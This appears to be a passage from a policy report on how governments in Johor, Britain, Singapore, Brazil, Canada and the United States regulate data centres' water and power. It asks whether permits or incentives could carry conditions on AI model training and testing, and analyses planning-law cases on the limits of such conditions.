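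State officials first restricted expansion by asking investors to hold off enlarging water-cooled sites for at least 18 months, until mid-2027 (Kamil, 2025, *Johor Data Centres Told To Postpone Expansions Until 2027*). According to AsiaNews, the date mattered because most of the state's water is in the centre and east, while demand is highest in the south, near Singapore, and the pipelines to carry water south would not be ready before then. Malaysia's trade ministry denied that water shortages had postponed any investment, EdgeProp reports in *No postponement of data centre investments due to water supply constraints*. Both accounts could be true if builders went ahead with cooling that needed no mains water. The ministry pointed to immersion cooling as a way to cut the water used for core cooling by almost 100%.

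Johor also stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centres. According to The Star's *Malaysia's data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*, Mohd Jafni told the state assembly that these could use as much as 50 million litres of water a day, up to 200 times as much as higher-tier sites. The Iskandarian puts a typical Tier 3 or Tier 4 site at 200,000 litres a day.

Neither figure comes with the size of the site, so the comparison means very little. At Johor's own WUE limit, each volume of water corresponds to this much computing:

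50,000,000 litres ÷ (24 hours × 1.8) = 1,157,000 kW, or about 1,160 MW

200,000 litres ÷ (24 hours × 1.8) = 4,630 kW, or about 4.6 MW

The whole difference could therefore come from comparing a very large site with a very small one. The imagined 100 MW site would need a WUE of about 21 litres per kilowatt-hour to use 50 million litres a day. That is roughly 14 times the amount needed to remove the computers' heat by evaporation alone, and no sensible cooling system wastes that much water. Fifty million litres a day is also more than double what Johor has allocated to its 19 operating data centres combined.

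The tiers come from a standard by the Uptime Institute, an American company that certifies data centres, and they rate protection against failure, not water use. A Tier 1 site has one path for power and cooling, and Tier 2 adds spare components. In a Tier 3 site, the operator can take any component out for maintenance without shutting down the computers. A Tier 4 site keeps running when a component fails. 3DTested's *Malaysian state of Johor drowns any ideas for Tier 1* argues that higher-tier sites tend to use less water because they have better planning and equipment. That may be true on average, but a builder can put evaporative cooling towers on a Tier 4 site or cool a Tier 1 site with air.

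Taken literally, the tier rule would let a builder qualify by adding backup equipment that saves no water, and it would exclude a Tier 1 site that used almost none. This could matter especially for AI training, because a developer that can resume training from saved copies of the model might reasonably prefer a cheaper site with less backup. The WUE limit and the cuts to water allocations probably save far more water than the tier rule. Officials may be using "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" as loose names for designs that use a lot of water and judging each project on its actual cooling, in which case the rule works better than its wording suggests.

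### How much water data centres take

In November 2026 Fazli told the Johor assembly that the 19 centres accounted for 1.05% of the state's treated water production, defending the government against the charge that data centres were draining its reservoirs (The Star, *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output*, 2026). That is 21.277 million litres out of 2,034 million. The Star and EconoTimes present this as the amount the centres use, but Berita Harian and Free Malaysia Today describe it as the amount the state has approved, so actual use may be lower.

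Fazli blamed drought and El Niño for falling levels at six dams, and said that none of the 19 data centres draws water from them. The statewide percentage is still a poor guide to local shortages, because all 19 centres depend on the same river and most of the demand is in the south. It also covers only the centres now operating.

The forecasts are much higher. Fadillah Yusof, the federal energy minister, expected data centres in Johor to need 384 million litres a day by 2030, according to Kamil. The property consultancy JLL estimates in AsiaOne that all the projects under construction or planned would bring Johor's capacity to 7,000 MW. If all of that capacity ran at full load with a WUE of 2.2, the limit in Malaysia's national guidelines, it would use 370 million litres a day, or 302 million at Johor's limit of 1.8. The minister's forecast therefore looks like an upper bound, close to what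 would happen if companies built everything by 2030 and cooled all of it by evaporation. With direct liquid cooling at a WUE of 0.2, the same capacity would need only 34 million litres a day.

Johor will be short of water even without the worst case. According to w.media, the state assembly heard that total demand would reach 2,700 million litres a day in 2030, about a third more than the state produces now.

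### State powers and federal powers

Johor can do a good deal on its own because Malaysia's states are responsible for water supply. *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (Alhadjri, 2026) reports that Johari Abdul Ghani, the federal trade minister, reminded parliament of this in October 2026. He complained that state governments "get excited" about data centres and promise water without working out how much they have.

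The National Water Services Commission, the federal regulator, also rules on data centres' requests for water. By 2024 it had received 101 applications from data centres in Johor and two other states. The law firm Rajah & Tann reports in *Data Centres Under the Environmental Spotlight* that the applicants requested more than 808 million litres a day and that the commission approved 142 million, less than 18%. According to the South China Morning Post, the commission's chairman, Charles Santiago, said there was not enough water to supply the data centres and that they would have to consider other sources.

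The local authority grants planning permission under a federal planning law. Rajah & Tann stresses that this permission does not replace federal environmental approval, which some projects also need. A company that starts such a project without environmental approval risks a fine of up to a million ringgit, and its directors may face prison. Every new data centre project and every expansion also needs approval from the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), which the federal government put in charge of evaluating and approving them in July 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

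| Decision | Who makes it | What it mainly concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting of the project | Johor's committee, with state and federal members | Water, power, cooling and location |
| Planning permission | Local council | Use of the land |
| Water supply | Johor's government, with a role for the federal regulator | Volume and source |
| Environmental approval, where the law requires it | Federal government | Pollution and other environmental effects |
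| Investment approval | MIDA, a federal agency | New projects and expansions |
| Tax allowance | Federal government, through MIDA | Investment that meets sustainability standards |
| Electricity | Federal government and the national electricity company | Supply capacity |

The federal and state governments can set different terms for the same site. Guidelines for the federal tax allowance, which is worth up to 100% of a company's qualifying capital investment, set a WUE of 2.2 or below for hyperscale data centres. A site designed for a WUE of 2.0 would meet that standard but exceed Johor's limit of 1.8. The builder could give up the allowance and ignore the federal figure, but it couldn't build in Johor without meeting the state's limit.

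In November 2026, Khairul Mohd Ali reported in *Johor kaji pusat data guna air terawat daripada sungai tercemar* (2026) that Johor was studying whether data centres could use treated water from polluted rivers. In December, a federal deputy minister said that states could soon get full authority over policies and tariffs for alternative water supplies to data centres, according to The Star's *States could gain authority to set data centre water policies, tariffs* (2026). That authority could considerably strengthen Johor's position, because data centres will depend more on reclaimed water as the state moves them off drinking water, and Johor would set its price and terms.

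The federal government controls electricity, but a new condition that applied only to future approvals would, as in Ireland, miss most of the growth in data centre demand up to 2030. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) reports that projects across Malaysia had approval for 12.3 GW of supply by August 2026, while the government expected their peak demand to reach only 8.39 GW by 2030.

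### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, after a decade of construction strained its land, water and electricity. It lifted the ban in January 2022, according to Fortune (2025), but has since allowed only limited new capacity through competitive selection. Saieed reports that Johor's data-centre capacity grew from about 10 MW in early 2021 to about 1,300 MW by November 2024.

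The later figure may include sites that were not yet running. JLL estimates the full pipeline at 7,000 MW, an eightfold increase, which implies that Johor had only about 875 MW in July 2026. By that lower figure, capacity still grew more than eightyfold in five years.

Singapore's pause on new data centres probably doesn't explain all of Johor's data-centre investment. AsiaOne calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of the pause and puts its gain at US$35 billion. By November 2025 Johor had approved projects worth 183 billion ringgit, or about US$45 billion, so the pause would account for more than three-quarters of the total if the two figures were comparable. They probably aren't, because the US$35 billion seems to be investment that came to Johor, and some of those companies might never have built in Singapore.

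The timing also suggests that Singapore's pause played a more modest role. Johor still had almost no capacity well into the pause's second year, and most of its growth came after Singapore had lifted the pause. Construction time explains part of this, since a company that turned to Johor in 2020 might not have opened a site until 2022 or later. But Fortune attributes a new wave of building to the AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI companies wanted larger sites than Singapore could easily have provided. Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore-based operator, opened the first phase of a 150 MW campus in Johor in 2024 and planned a 200 MW campus nearby.

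Johor also attracted data centres with cheap land, affordable power and closer ties with Singapore. In *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024), Rajah & Tann expected a planned special economic zone to bring in still more by making it easier to move goods and people between the two. These attractions would have drawn some investment even if Singapore had never paused new data centres.

Singapore's pause probably affected where the industry went more than how big it became. It gave companies that wanted to be near Singapore a reason to try Johor, and by the time the AI boom began, Johor had builders, contractors and officials with some experience of data centres. Calculating the percentage displaced would require an estimate of what Singapore would have approved without the pause, and none of these figures provides one.

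Singapore did not fully escape the strain on resources either. Johor is obliged to supply it with water, as one of The Star's experts points out, and some of the demand that Singapore turned away now falls on Johor. Johor's own restrictions may now be pushing demand elsewhere too. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that Thailand was already seeing more enquiries.

### Whose models train in Johor

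A host state that wants to influence AI training first needs to know whether any takes place on its territory. For Johor, there is little public evidence either way. Many companies that develop AI models have a presence there. AsiaOne lists Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba among the investors that followed Singapore's pause, and Fortune adds Nvidia, Alphabet, Oracle and the Chinese data centre operator GDS. OpenAI has an agreement with Firmus for dedicated computing at two sites in Malaysia.

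None of this shows that a particular developer has trained a particular model in Johor. A cloud company can own a data centre and rent it to thousands of customers, and a developer can use dedicated capacity entirely for inference. Johor's closeness to Singapore would suit inference, because users get faster answers from nearby computers. Training can take place almost anywhere with enough power and chips, so large campuses in Johor could also be used for training.

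It is also uncertain whether Chinese developers train AI models in Malaysia. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that some Malaysian projects depend on Chinese demand and that American limits on advanced chips could leave them exposed. So it is plausible that Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia that they would struggle to buy at home. But neither demand for computing nor Tencent's or Alibaba's investment in a building is evidence of a training run.

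Malaysia may already have made approval depend on what the computers are for. In February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that the country had for nearly two years restricted new data centres unrelated to AI to protect its power and water, according to *Malaysia is saying No the wrong types of Data Center* in the newsletter jssezmonitor. If officials applied this restriction, they must have asked builders about the intended use. Separating AI from other computing is easier than separating training from inference, but Johor's committee could at least ask each applicant which AI developers will rent the site and whether they plan to train models there. The builder may not know when it applies, so the committee would have to ask again once the operator had signed its customers.

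## Conditions that already go beyond power and water

Several governments now consider what a data centre's computers are used for. Britain offers quicker grid connections to sites that serve the national interest, Brazil gives tax relief to operators that keep some computing for the Brazilian market, and a few places refuse to supply electricity to new cryptocurrency mines. But none of these governments makes permission depend on testing an AI model or reporting a training run. The closest is a bill in the United States Congress, not yet passed, that would stop data centre construction until the country had a law requiring federal approval of AI products before their release.

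### Britain's Data Centre Covenant

HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, set out the country's terms in *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on 28 October alongside the annual budget. The government encourages every data centre to meet the covenant's five tests, but only "strategic" ones that do so qualify for extra help. Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, quotes the government as offering "faster and more certain delivery" in return for responsible development.

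The government wants much more capacity and estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by 2030. Clark and colleagues put the country's existing data centres of all kinds at about 2 GW. The imagined 100-megawatt site would supply a sixtieth of the 6 GW. The Treasury's reasoning is partly about AI policy, since it wants secure local access to AI models and thinks domestic capacity will keep Britain "in the conversation internationally".

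Most of the tests are about resources and local benefits. Under the first, data centres should cover any energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request. Under the second, strategic sites should have a Local Benefit Plan agreed with the community, which would pay for things like parks and transport on top of the contributions planning law already requires.

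Under the third test, which covers the environment, new sites should use little public water, offer their waste heat to neighbours who can use it, and have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower. PUE is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. The imagined site draws 120 MW to run 100 MW of computers, so its PUE is 1.2 and it would meet this requirement. Under the fourth test, developers should create local jobs and apprenticeships and favour British suppliers, including makers of AI hardware.

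The fifth test, "Strengthen Britain's security", comes closest to what the computers do. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), data centres should:

- give the National Health Service and other public services secure and reliable access to computing
- work with national technical authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)
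- share relevant information with the government
- take part in government exercises on prioritising essential services

The first of these conditions concerns how the data centre is used. An operator that promises computing to hospitals has to know which customers are on its machines and may have to displace some of them in an emergency. A government that can ask for that could also ask the operator to reserve some capacity for a public body that tests models.

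The duty to share "relevant information" is vague enough to cover a large training run, but the duties around it deal with cyberattacks and interruptions to public services, so an operator would probably take it to cover only those. In its introduction, the Treasury praises the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the security test mentions no role for the institute.

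British ministers can set much more precise requirements when they want information. A cyber security bill on their agenda in May 2026 would require data centres to report cyber incidents to their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours, and to send a full report within 72 hours, according to the law firm BCLP. This duty would cover an attack on the data centre, but presumably not the discovery that a model trained there could help someone carry out an attack.

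### What Britain offers in return

A new Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the Minister for AI, will coordinate government help for sites with enough strategic value. According to Bot Mutiny, the government intends to reserve grid connections for these sites and reallocate capacity when other projects leave the queue. It will also work with the network companies to find places where power may be available before 2030. On-site generation is a last resort for "exceptionally strategic" sites that these measures do not connect in time.

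This help could be very valuable to an AI developer. If the government could get the imagined site its connection by 2029 instead of 2033, the developer would gain four years, enough for several generations of models, and might accept some fairly unusual conditions in return.

The government also plans to help strategic sites take over connection contracts that other data centres hold. Unlike Ireland's 2021 direction, this could bring some older capacity under new conditions when a contract is transferred. The current holder would presumably have to agree, since the plan is to "facilitate" transfers.

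The government has not yet decided what makes a data centre strategic, how much a Local Benefit Plan should cost, or which additional criteria strategic projects will have to meet. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers worry the uncertainty could complicate developers' choices. Bot Mutiny found no penalty for a site that fails a test.

Kat Jones, who coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland, told Alexander (2026) that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". Her concern is the climate, but a safety condition would have the same weakness. The government can refuse to help a site that won't make commitments, but it has much less to withhold once the site has its grid connection, and the covenant states no way to take that connection back.

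The unfinished criteria are an obvious place for ministers to add a safety condition. They could, for example, give priority only to sites whose AI developers let the AI Security Institute test their models. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that objected could still apply for an ordinary connection. The main obstacle may be the 6 GW target, since every extra condition is likely to reduce the number of sites that qualify.

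### Singapore's competition for capacity

Singapore makes builders compete for the capacity it has released since its pause on new data centres. The latest round was open from December 2025 to the end of March 2026. The law firm Mallesons describes it as the most significant opportunity to enter or expand in the market since the pause began.

The Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) run the competition. Their *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out strategic, economic and environmental criteria. To meet the strategic criteria, an applicant has to show how its project would make Singapore a more attractive "trusted hub" for technology such as AI. For the economic criteria, the applicant states how much it will spend and proposes activities such as research partnerships or training for local workers.

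The environmental requirements are more exact. A site needs a PUE of 1.25 or better at full computing load, slightly stricter than Britain's 1.3. At least half of its power must come from a short list of sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, or solar panels on the building.

More than 20 companies or groups applied and four were selected, according to EDB and IMDA's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres each provisionally received 50 MW. The imagined site would need twice what each received. The agencies will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

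When several applicants compete for each place, a government can get more than its minimum terms. EDB and IMDA report that all four winners promised to exceed the minimum environmental requirements, though it is hard to tell by how much. The agencies describe the winners' share of green power once as "more than 50%" and once as "at least 50%", and the minimum was 50%.

A competition could be a good way to set safety conditions because officials would not have to specify them all in advance. They could ask each applicant what it would do about dangerous models and favour the best answer. One applicant might offer to rent only to AI developers that publish their test results, while another might offer a government laboratory free computing time. But officials would have to compare very different promises.

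Another difficulty is that all four winners rent data centre space to other companies, so they would need their customers' cooperation to keep a promise about AI training. Singapore counted the ability to bring advanced AI computing to the country in the winners' favour, so it clearly cares about what the sites will do, but the published criteria don't mention testing the models.

Singapore also has a separate scheme for companies that offer it unusually large strategic or economic benefits. A company that wanted to train its own models there could approach the government directly through it and would have more room to negotiate individual terms.

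### Brazil's tax relief and its domestic quota

In September 2026, Brazil enacted Law 15.504, which creates a tax incentive scheme called Redata. Participating companies must give something in return for the tax relief and face penalties if they break the rules, according to *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026), from the Brazilian senate's news service, Senado Notícias.

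The main benefit of Brazil's data-centre incentive law is a five-year suspension of federal taxes on equipment. Correio do Povo's *Entenda o que muda com a lei que dá incentivos fiscais* reports that companies must use clean energy and reserve part of their computing for the Brazilian market. The lower house's version of the bill set the minimum share at 10% of processing capacity, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Brazil Lower House Approves Bill on Tax Incentive for Data Processing Centers* (2026).

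A temporary measure from 2025, which lapsed before the new law, also set the quota at 10%. It lowered the quota by a fifth in Brazil's North, Northeast and Central-West regions (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The imagined site would have had to reserve 10 MW of computing for Brazil, or 8 MW in one of those regions. Companies also had to spend 2% of the value of the equipment they bought under the scheme on research and development in Brazil. If the site's servers cost $3 billion, that would have been $60 million.

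A domestic quota is a resource condition because it shares out something scarce, but officials can't check it with a meter as they can a limit on water or power. They need to know who the operator's customers are and how much computing each one uses. They also have to decide what counts as Brazilian use. For example, a foreign AI developer's local subsidiary might rent the whole 10 MW and train a model for customers in other countries.

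The same customer records would be useful to a government interested in AI training. A company that rented 60 MW of the site for four months without a break could plausibly be doing a large training run, or running a popular service. The quota would give officials a reason to keep asking who was renting the computers, though it wouldn't reveal what a developer was training.

In the version of Brazil's scheme that Bloomberg Tax describes, the government first suspends the tax and converts the suspension to a zero rate only after the company has met its commitments and installed the equipment in its data centre. Until then, the company risks having to pay. A government could similarly delay the conversion until an AI developer had handed over its safety tests. It would lose this leverage once the suspension ended, but a site can train models for many years after its first servers clear customs.

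Jornal de Brasília's *Redata aguarda regras sobre energia e importação após sanção de Lula* (2026) reports that the law requires certain kinds of energy without defining which sources qualify, and that governments and companies were lobbying over the definition. Defining an adequate safety test would probably attract at least as much lobbying, and officials would have far less experience to draw on than energy ministries, which have classified power plants for decades.

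### Cryptocurrency mines and the right to electricity

Electricity suppliers usually have to serve any customer in their area who can pay, and may not discriminate unduly between customers. Cryptocurrency mining has tested how far governments can make exceptions to these rules based on how a customer uses the power. In mining, computers compete to solve numerical puzzles that secure a currency such as bitcoin, and the winners receive new coins. The industry uses a lot of electricity and employs few people.

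In December 2022, British Columbia paused new electricity connections for cryptocurrency miners for 18 months. The provincial cabinet directed the utilities regulator to relieve BC Hydro, the public electricity company, of its duty to supply them during that period. Conifex Timber, a forestry company that had planned to start mining cryptocurrency, challenged the order in court. Its two proposed sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, an average draw of about 285 MW.

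In February 2024 a judge of the province's Supreme Court found that the pause was reasonable and not unduly discriminatory, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the company's appeal in 2025. A federal court in Washington State had reached a similar result in 2020, after miners objected to the higher rates that a public utility in Grant County charged what it called "evolving industries".

British Columbia has since moved to make its ban on new mining connections permanent and has set aside power for computing it does want. In its first two-year round, it planned to offer 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres, with applicants competing for both. The imagined site, at 120 MW, would take two-fifths of the AI share. The province is clearly allocating electricity by type of computing, though it treats all AI alike.

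In 2019 Québec's energy regulator created a separate class of customer for blockchain computing, which includes cryptocurrency mining, and set a quota of 300 MW for new projects. These customers had to cut their electricity use for up to 300 hours a year when the supplier, Hydro-Québec, asked. Hydro-Québec later sought to withdraw the unclaimed part of the quota.

Since 2023, most new industrial projects in Québec that want 5 MW or more have needed approval from a minister, who considers their economic, social and environmental effects as well as the grid's capacity. The social effects could conceivably include risks from an AI model, but the province introduced the rule to ration electricity, and using it to regulate AI training would go far beyond that purpose.

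Norway's government announced in June 2025 that it was preparing a temporary ban on new data centres that use the most power-intensive kind of cryptocurrency mining. It said the ban would save electricity for other industries. Denmark is taking a broader approach and putting data centres at the back of the queue for grid connections, according to Alexander.

The Canadian and American rulings give some support to a government that wants to treat computing loads differently. But the reasons in these cases had to do with electricity: how much the miners used, what the community got in return, or how risky they were as customers. Suppose two AI developers each want 100 MW, would put the same strain on the grid and would create about the same number of jobs, but only one has agreed to test its model for dangerous abilities. A utility that connected that developer and refused the other would need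 a different reason, and these courts didn't have to decide whether safety would be good enough.

Mining is also much easier to recognise. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do almost nothing else, so an inspector could identify a mine by looking at the equipment. Training and inference can use the same chips. A separate allocation for AI is practical, but one for inference alone would require a way to check what the chips were doing after installation.

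### Temporary halts in New York and elsewhere

A government can also stop construction while it works out its rules. In July 2026 New York state ordered a halt of up to a year on data centres of 50 MW or more, on environmental grounds. The imagined site would be well above that threshold.

Counties and towns in Georgia, Indiana, Michigan and several other states have passed their own moratoriums on new data centres. They mostly use their land-use powers, and typically pause applications for some months while they rewrite their zoning rules. Residents tend to complain about noise, electricity bills, water and the loss of farmland.

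These halts apply to builders regardless of what their customers plan to do. An AI developer with an excellent safety record would wait as long as one with no record, and neither could shorten the wait by testing a model. When the halt ends, officials will have new rules on the environment or land use. A state could still use a halt to write a safety condition, but someone would have to propose it.

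### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would impose a halt across the United States, and when the halt ended would depend partly on AI safety. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed it in 2026 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative. The table lists its main clauses on data centres and how they would affect the imagined site if it were in the United States.

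| Clause | What it would do | Effect on the imagined site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites covered | Cover sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", and sites above 20 MW built for high-powered or liquid-cooled servers | Covered, at six times the power limit |
| Halt | Stop the construction and upgrading of new and existing AI data centres | Work stops even if the site is half built; finished parts can keep running |
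| Conditions for resuming | Require laws on the review of AI products, the sharing of AI's economic gains and the effects of new data centres | The builder cannot meet these conditions by itself |
| End of the halt | Require a law that expressly ends it | The energy department could not grant an early release |
| Public reports | Make the energy department report every quarter on each site's finances, energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and jobs | Reports would not have to name customers or models |
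| Checks | Allow subpoenas, written questions, inspections and conditions on future permits | Federal officials could inspect the site |

The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first covers any site that develops or operates AI models at scale, whatever its size, though the bill doesn't define "at scale". The second covers any site that exceeds 20 MW and can either deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack of servers or cool its hardware with liquid.

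The physical definition is easy to apply because an inspector doesn't need to know what the computers are running. It would also cover some sites that have little to do with AI, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting. Neither definition separates training from inference. Adjoining buildings under common control count as one site, which would stop a company from dividing the imagined site into six 20 MW buildings to avoid the limit.

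The bill's ban on upgrades could matter as much as its ban on new buildings. It would probably prohibit American operators from replacing ordinary servers with AI chips, which Irish operators can do under their existing grid contracts. The bill doesn't define upgrading, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover routine replacement of broken or outdated chips.

The safety condition, the first requirement for resuming construction, is that Congress pass a law under which the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective". The review would also consider workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". American drug regulation is broadly similar, in that companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it.

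The bill leaves Congress to create this review and decide which agency would carry it out, which products it would cover and what a company would have to prove. More importantly for a host state, the safety condition applies to releasing a product, not to training it. A developer could finish training a dangerous model and use it internally, or have it stolen, before the review began.

The other requirements go beyond safety. New laws would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and ensure that the public shares in the wealth it creates. New data centres would not be allowed to raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could approve or reject them. Even if Congress agreed on a thorough review of AI models, meeting the other requirements could still take years.

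The list would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law whether or not it had dealt with AI safety. The list is better understood as what the sponsors want in exchange for allowing construction to resume. A separate clause would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

Congress has not passed the bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez will have to reintroduce it.

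### Whether construction is a good thing to hold back

The most practical argument for halting construction is that companies can't easily hide it. A building that needs more than 100 MW is harder to conceal than a training run, and it takes long enough to build that officials have time to intervene. A national halt would also affect most of the large AI companies at once, which would give them a shared reason to accept a safety law if that were a condition of building again.

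A halt on construction could also help with competition between AI companies. The bill's findings include statements by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that they would support a pause or an attempt to slow down if others did the same. No company can arrange that alone, but a law that stops everyone's construction would at least meet the condition among companies building in the United States. Slower growth in computing might also limit the size of future training runs, which would make a halt useful even before Congress had agreed on a safety review.

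The main argument against a halt is that AI developers train models in existing data centres, which would keep running. A developer could respond by using more of its chips for training. If a company used 80% of its computing for inference, the upper end of the earlier estimate for AI as a whole, moving a quarter of its inference chips to training would double its training capacity, from 20% of its total to 40%. This would be expensive because the company would have to serve fewer customers, but it wouldn't need any new buildings.

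A halt is also a poor way to influence any particular company, because an AI developer that tests its models has to wait for Congress just like one that refuses. With a safety condition attached to a permit, only the developer that tests could use the site. Companies might lobby for repeal of the halt rather than accept a safety law, especially one with so many other demands attached. They could also build abroad, unless other countries adopted similar rules or the export ban stopped them.

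The bill's sponsors are trying to put pressure on Congress and the whole industry, and halting construction may be a reasonable way to do that. A halt would do less for a state or province that wants to make one training run safer, because such a government can't pass a national law on AI products and a halt wouldn't give it an agreement with the developer.

### No safety condition on training so far

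No permit, grid contract or incentive scheme described here requires an AI developer to test a model or take safety measures during training. There seems to be no public example elsewhere either. An unpublished one may exist, because governments and companies often keep investment agreements confidential, but a secret condition would be of little use as a precedent.

The conditions may depend partly on who writes them. Energy and planning officials ask for things they know how to measure, and governments that worry about AI models usually give responsibility for them to a different department. Britain has a body that tests advanced models, and its Minister for AI will chair the group that decides which data centres get help with the grid. The government could connect the two by adding a safety test to the group's criteria, which it has yet to publish.

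## Whether domestic law lets a permit carry a safety condition

Most existing data-centre permits probably can't carry a safety condition on AI training. A public body has only the powers the law gives it, and it may use each power only for the purposes of the statute that grants it. If an energy regulator used an electricity law to demand safety tests, the AI developer could ask a court to strike down the demand. A government that wants such a condition will usually need to pass a new law or offer the developer something in exchange for agreeing to it.

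### Powers and their purposes

The leading English case is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). Dairy farmers near London complained about the prices a marketing board paid them. The minister could send complaints to an investigating committee but refused, partly because a finding in the farmers' favour might have embarrassed him. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that even an apparently unlimited discretion must be used to serve the policy and objects of the Act that grants it. Irish and Malaysian courts start from the same rule.

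*Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985) is closer to the problem of AI training. The council barred a rugby club from a public ground for a year because three members had joined a tour of South Africa under apartheid and the club would not condemn the tour in the terms the council wanted. The council had wide powers over its own land, and many people supported its cause, but the House of Lords found that it had misused those powers to punish a club that had broken no law. A water authority that cut off a site until the developer tested its model would face much the same objection, because it would be withholding water over something lawful and unrelated to water.

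A public body may gain a side benefit from a power it uses properly. In *Westminster Corporation v London and North Western Railway* (1905), a council with power to build public toilets put them under a street, with an entrance on each side, so people could also cross through the passage. The railway company argued that the council really wanted a subway, which it had no power to build. The House of Lords upheld the scheme because building the toilets was a genuine purpose.

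A grid company still has a good electrical reason to ask for notice of large training runs, because AI training can make a site's load swing sharply. At the imagined site, the operator might have to state when a run will start, how long it will last and how much the load will vary. An AI safety agency would want the same information, though confidentiality rules might stop the grid company from sharing it. The grid company could not use the electrical reason to ask for safety test results. If internal emails showed that officials had invented that reason as a pretext for regulating the models, a court could strike down the notice requirement too.

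Officials have less basis for attaching a safety condition to a water permit. Training and inference heat the same chips, which are cooled the same way in both cases, so a water authority has little reason to ask which one a site is doing.

### The tests for planning conditions

Planning authorities look more promising at first, because English law lets them attach whatever conditions they "think fit". The courts have narrowed this a good deal. Under *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), a condition must:

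- serve a planning purpose and not some other aim, however worthy
- fairly and reasonably relate to the development that the authority is permitting
- not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it

In that case, a company had permission to store rubber in two old aircraft hangars on condition that it later demolished them. Removing ugly hangars was a valid planning purpose, but the condition failed because the permission was for a change of use and the demolition was unrelated to that change. Under national policy, conditions should also be necessary, precise and enforceable.

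A developer's consent does not make an unrelated permit condition lawful. In *Wright v Forest of Dean District Council* (2019), a company seeking permission for a wind turbine promised 4% of its turnover to a community fund. The council counted the promise in the project's favour and made it a condition of the permission. A local resident sued, and the company lost its permission. The UK Supreme Court held that the money served no planning purpose and did not relate to the use of the land. An AI developer that volunteered for safety tests to win over a planning committee could lose its permission in the same way.

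Irish law is similar. Planning authorities must confine themselves to "proper planning and sustainable development", and their conditions must relate to the development they are permitting. In *Ashbourne Holdings v An Bord Pleanála* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down conditions that required the owners of a golf course on the Old Head of Kinsale to let the public in. Irish courts are slow to call a planning decision unreasonable, however. Under *O'Keeffe v An Bord Pleanála* (1993), a challenger has to show that the planners had no relevant material to support their decision. A court would therefore be more likely to strike down a safety condition for having an improper purpose than for being unreasonable.

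One objection in a recent Irish planning dispute concerned what data centres are used for. An American firm had chosen County Mayo for a data centre because grid capacity was short around Dublin. The novelist Sally Rooney objected, arguing that much of the activity in data centres was advertising, which she called "pointless". The project lost its planning permission in September 2026 because of its effect on the climate, not the use of its computers, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026).

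The leading Malaysian case is *Pengarah Tanah dan Galian v Sri Lempah Enterprise* (1979). A company in Kuala Lumpur asked to subdivide and develop land that it owned permanently. The land office agreed, provided the company gave up its permanent title for a 99-year lease. The Federal Court drew on the English planning cases and struck down the condition because the length of the title had nothing to do with the proposed development. The case concerned land law, but its reasoning also covers planning permission. Johor's data-centre committee can ask whether a project would "add value to Johor", which sounds broad enough to include the safety of AI models. But the local council that grants planning permission would still need a reason connected with land use to include a safety condition.

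### Two sample conditions

Suppose a planning authority attaches two conditions to the permission for the imagined 100 MW site. The first requires the AI developer to notify a government agency before starting any training run above a compute threshold. The second requires the developer to pause each large run at set points and continue only if the model passes a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

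| Test | Reporting large training runs | Passing a capability test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning purpose | Probably fails; the report concerns the model and has no bearing on the use of land | Fails for the same reason |
| Fair relation to the development | Weak; the run happens in the building, but its effects on neighbours don't depend on its size in FLOP | Very weak; the harm could occur anywhere |
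| Reasonableness | Probably passes, since a report is cheap and the threshold is a number | Doubtful; planners cannot judge the test and the builder may not control the model |

A planning authority would have a much better case for conditions about local danger, such as fences and guards at a data centre that might become a target, than for conditions about what a model trained there could do. The best argument for conditions on the model is that planning law already covers dangerous activities. For example, authorities keep houses away from chemical plants and limit what a warehouse may store. But those dangers depend on where the site is, and moving it fifty kilometres would protect the people who now live next to it. A model could do the same things wherever it was trained.

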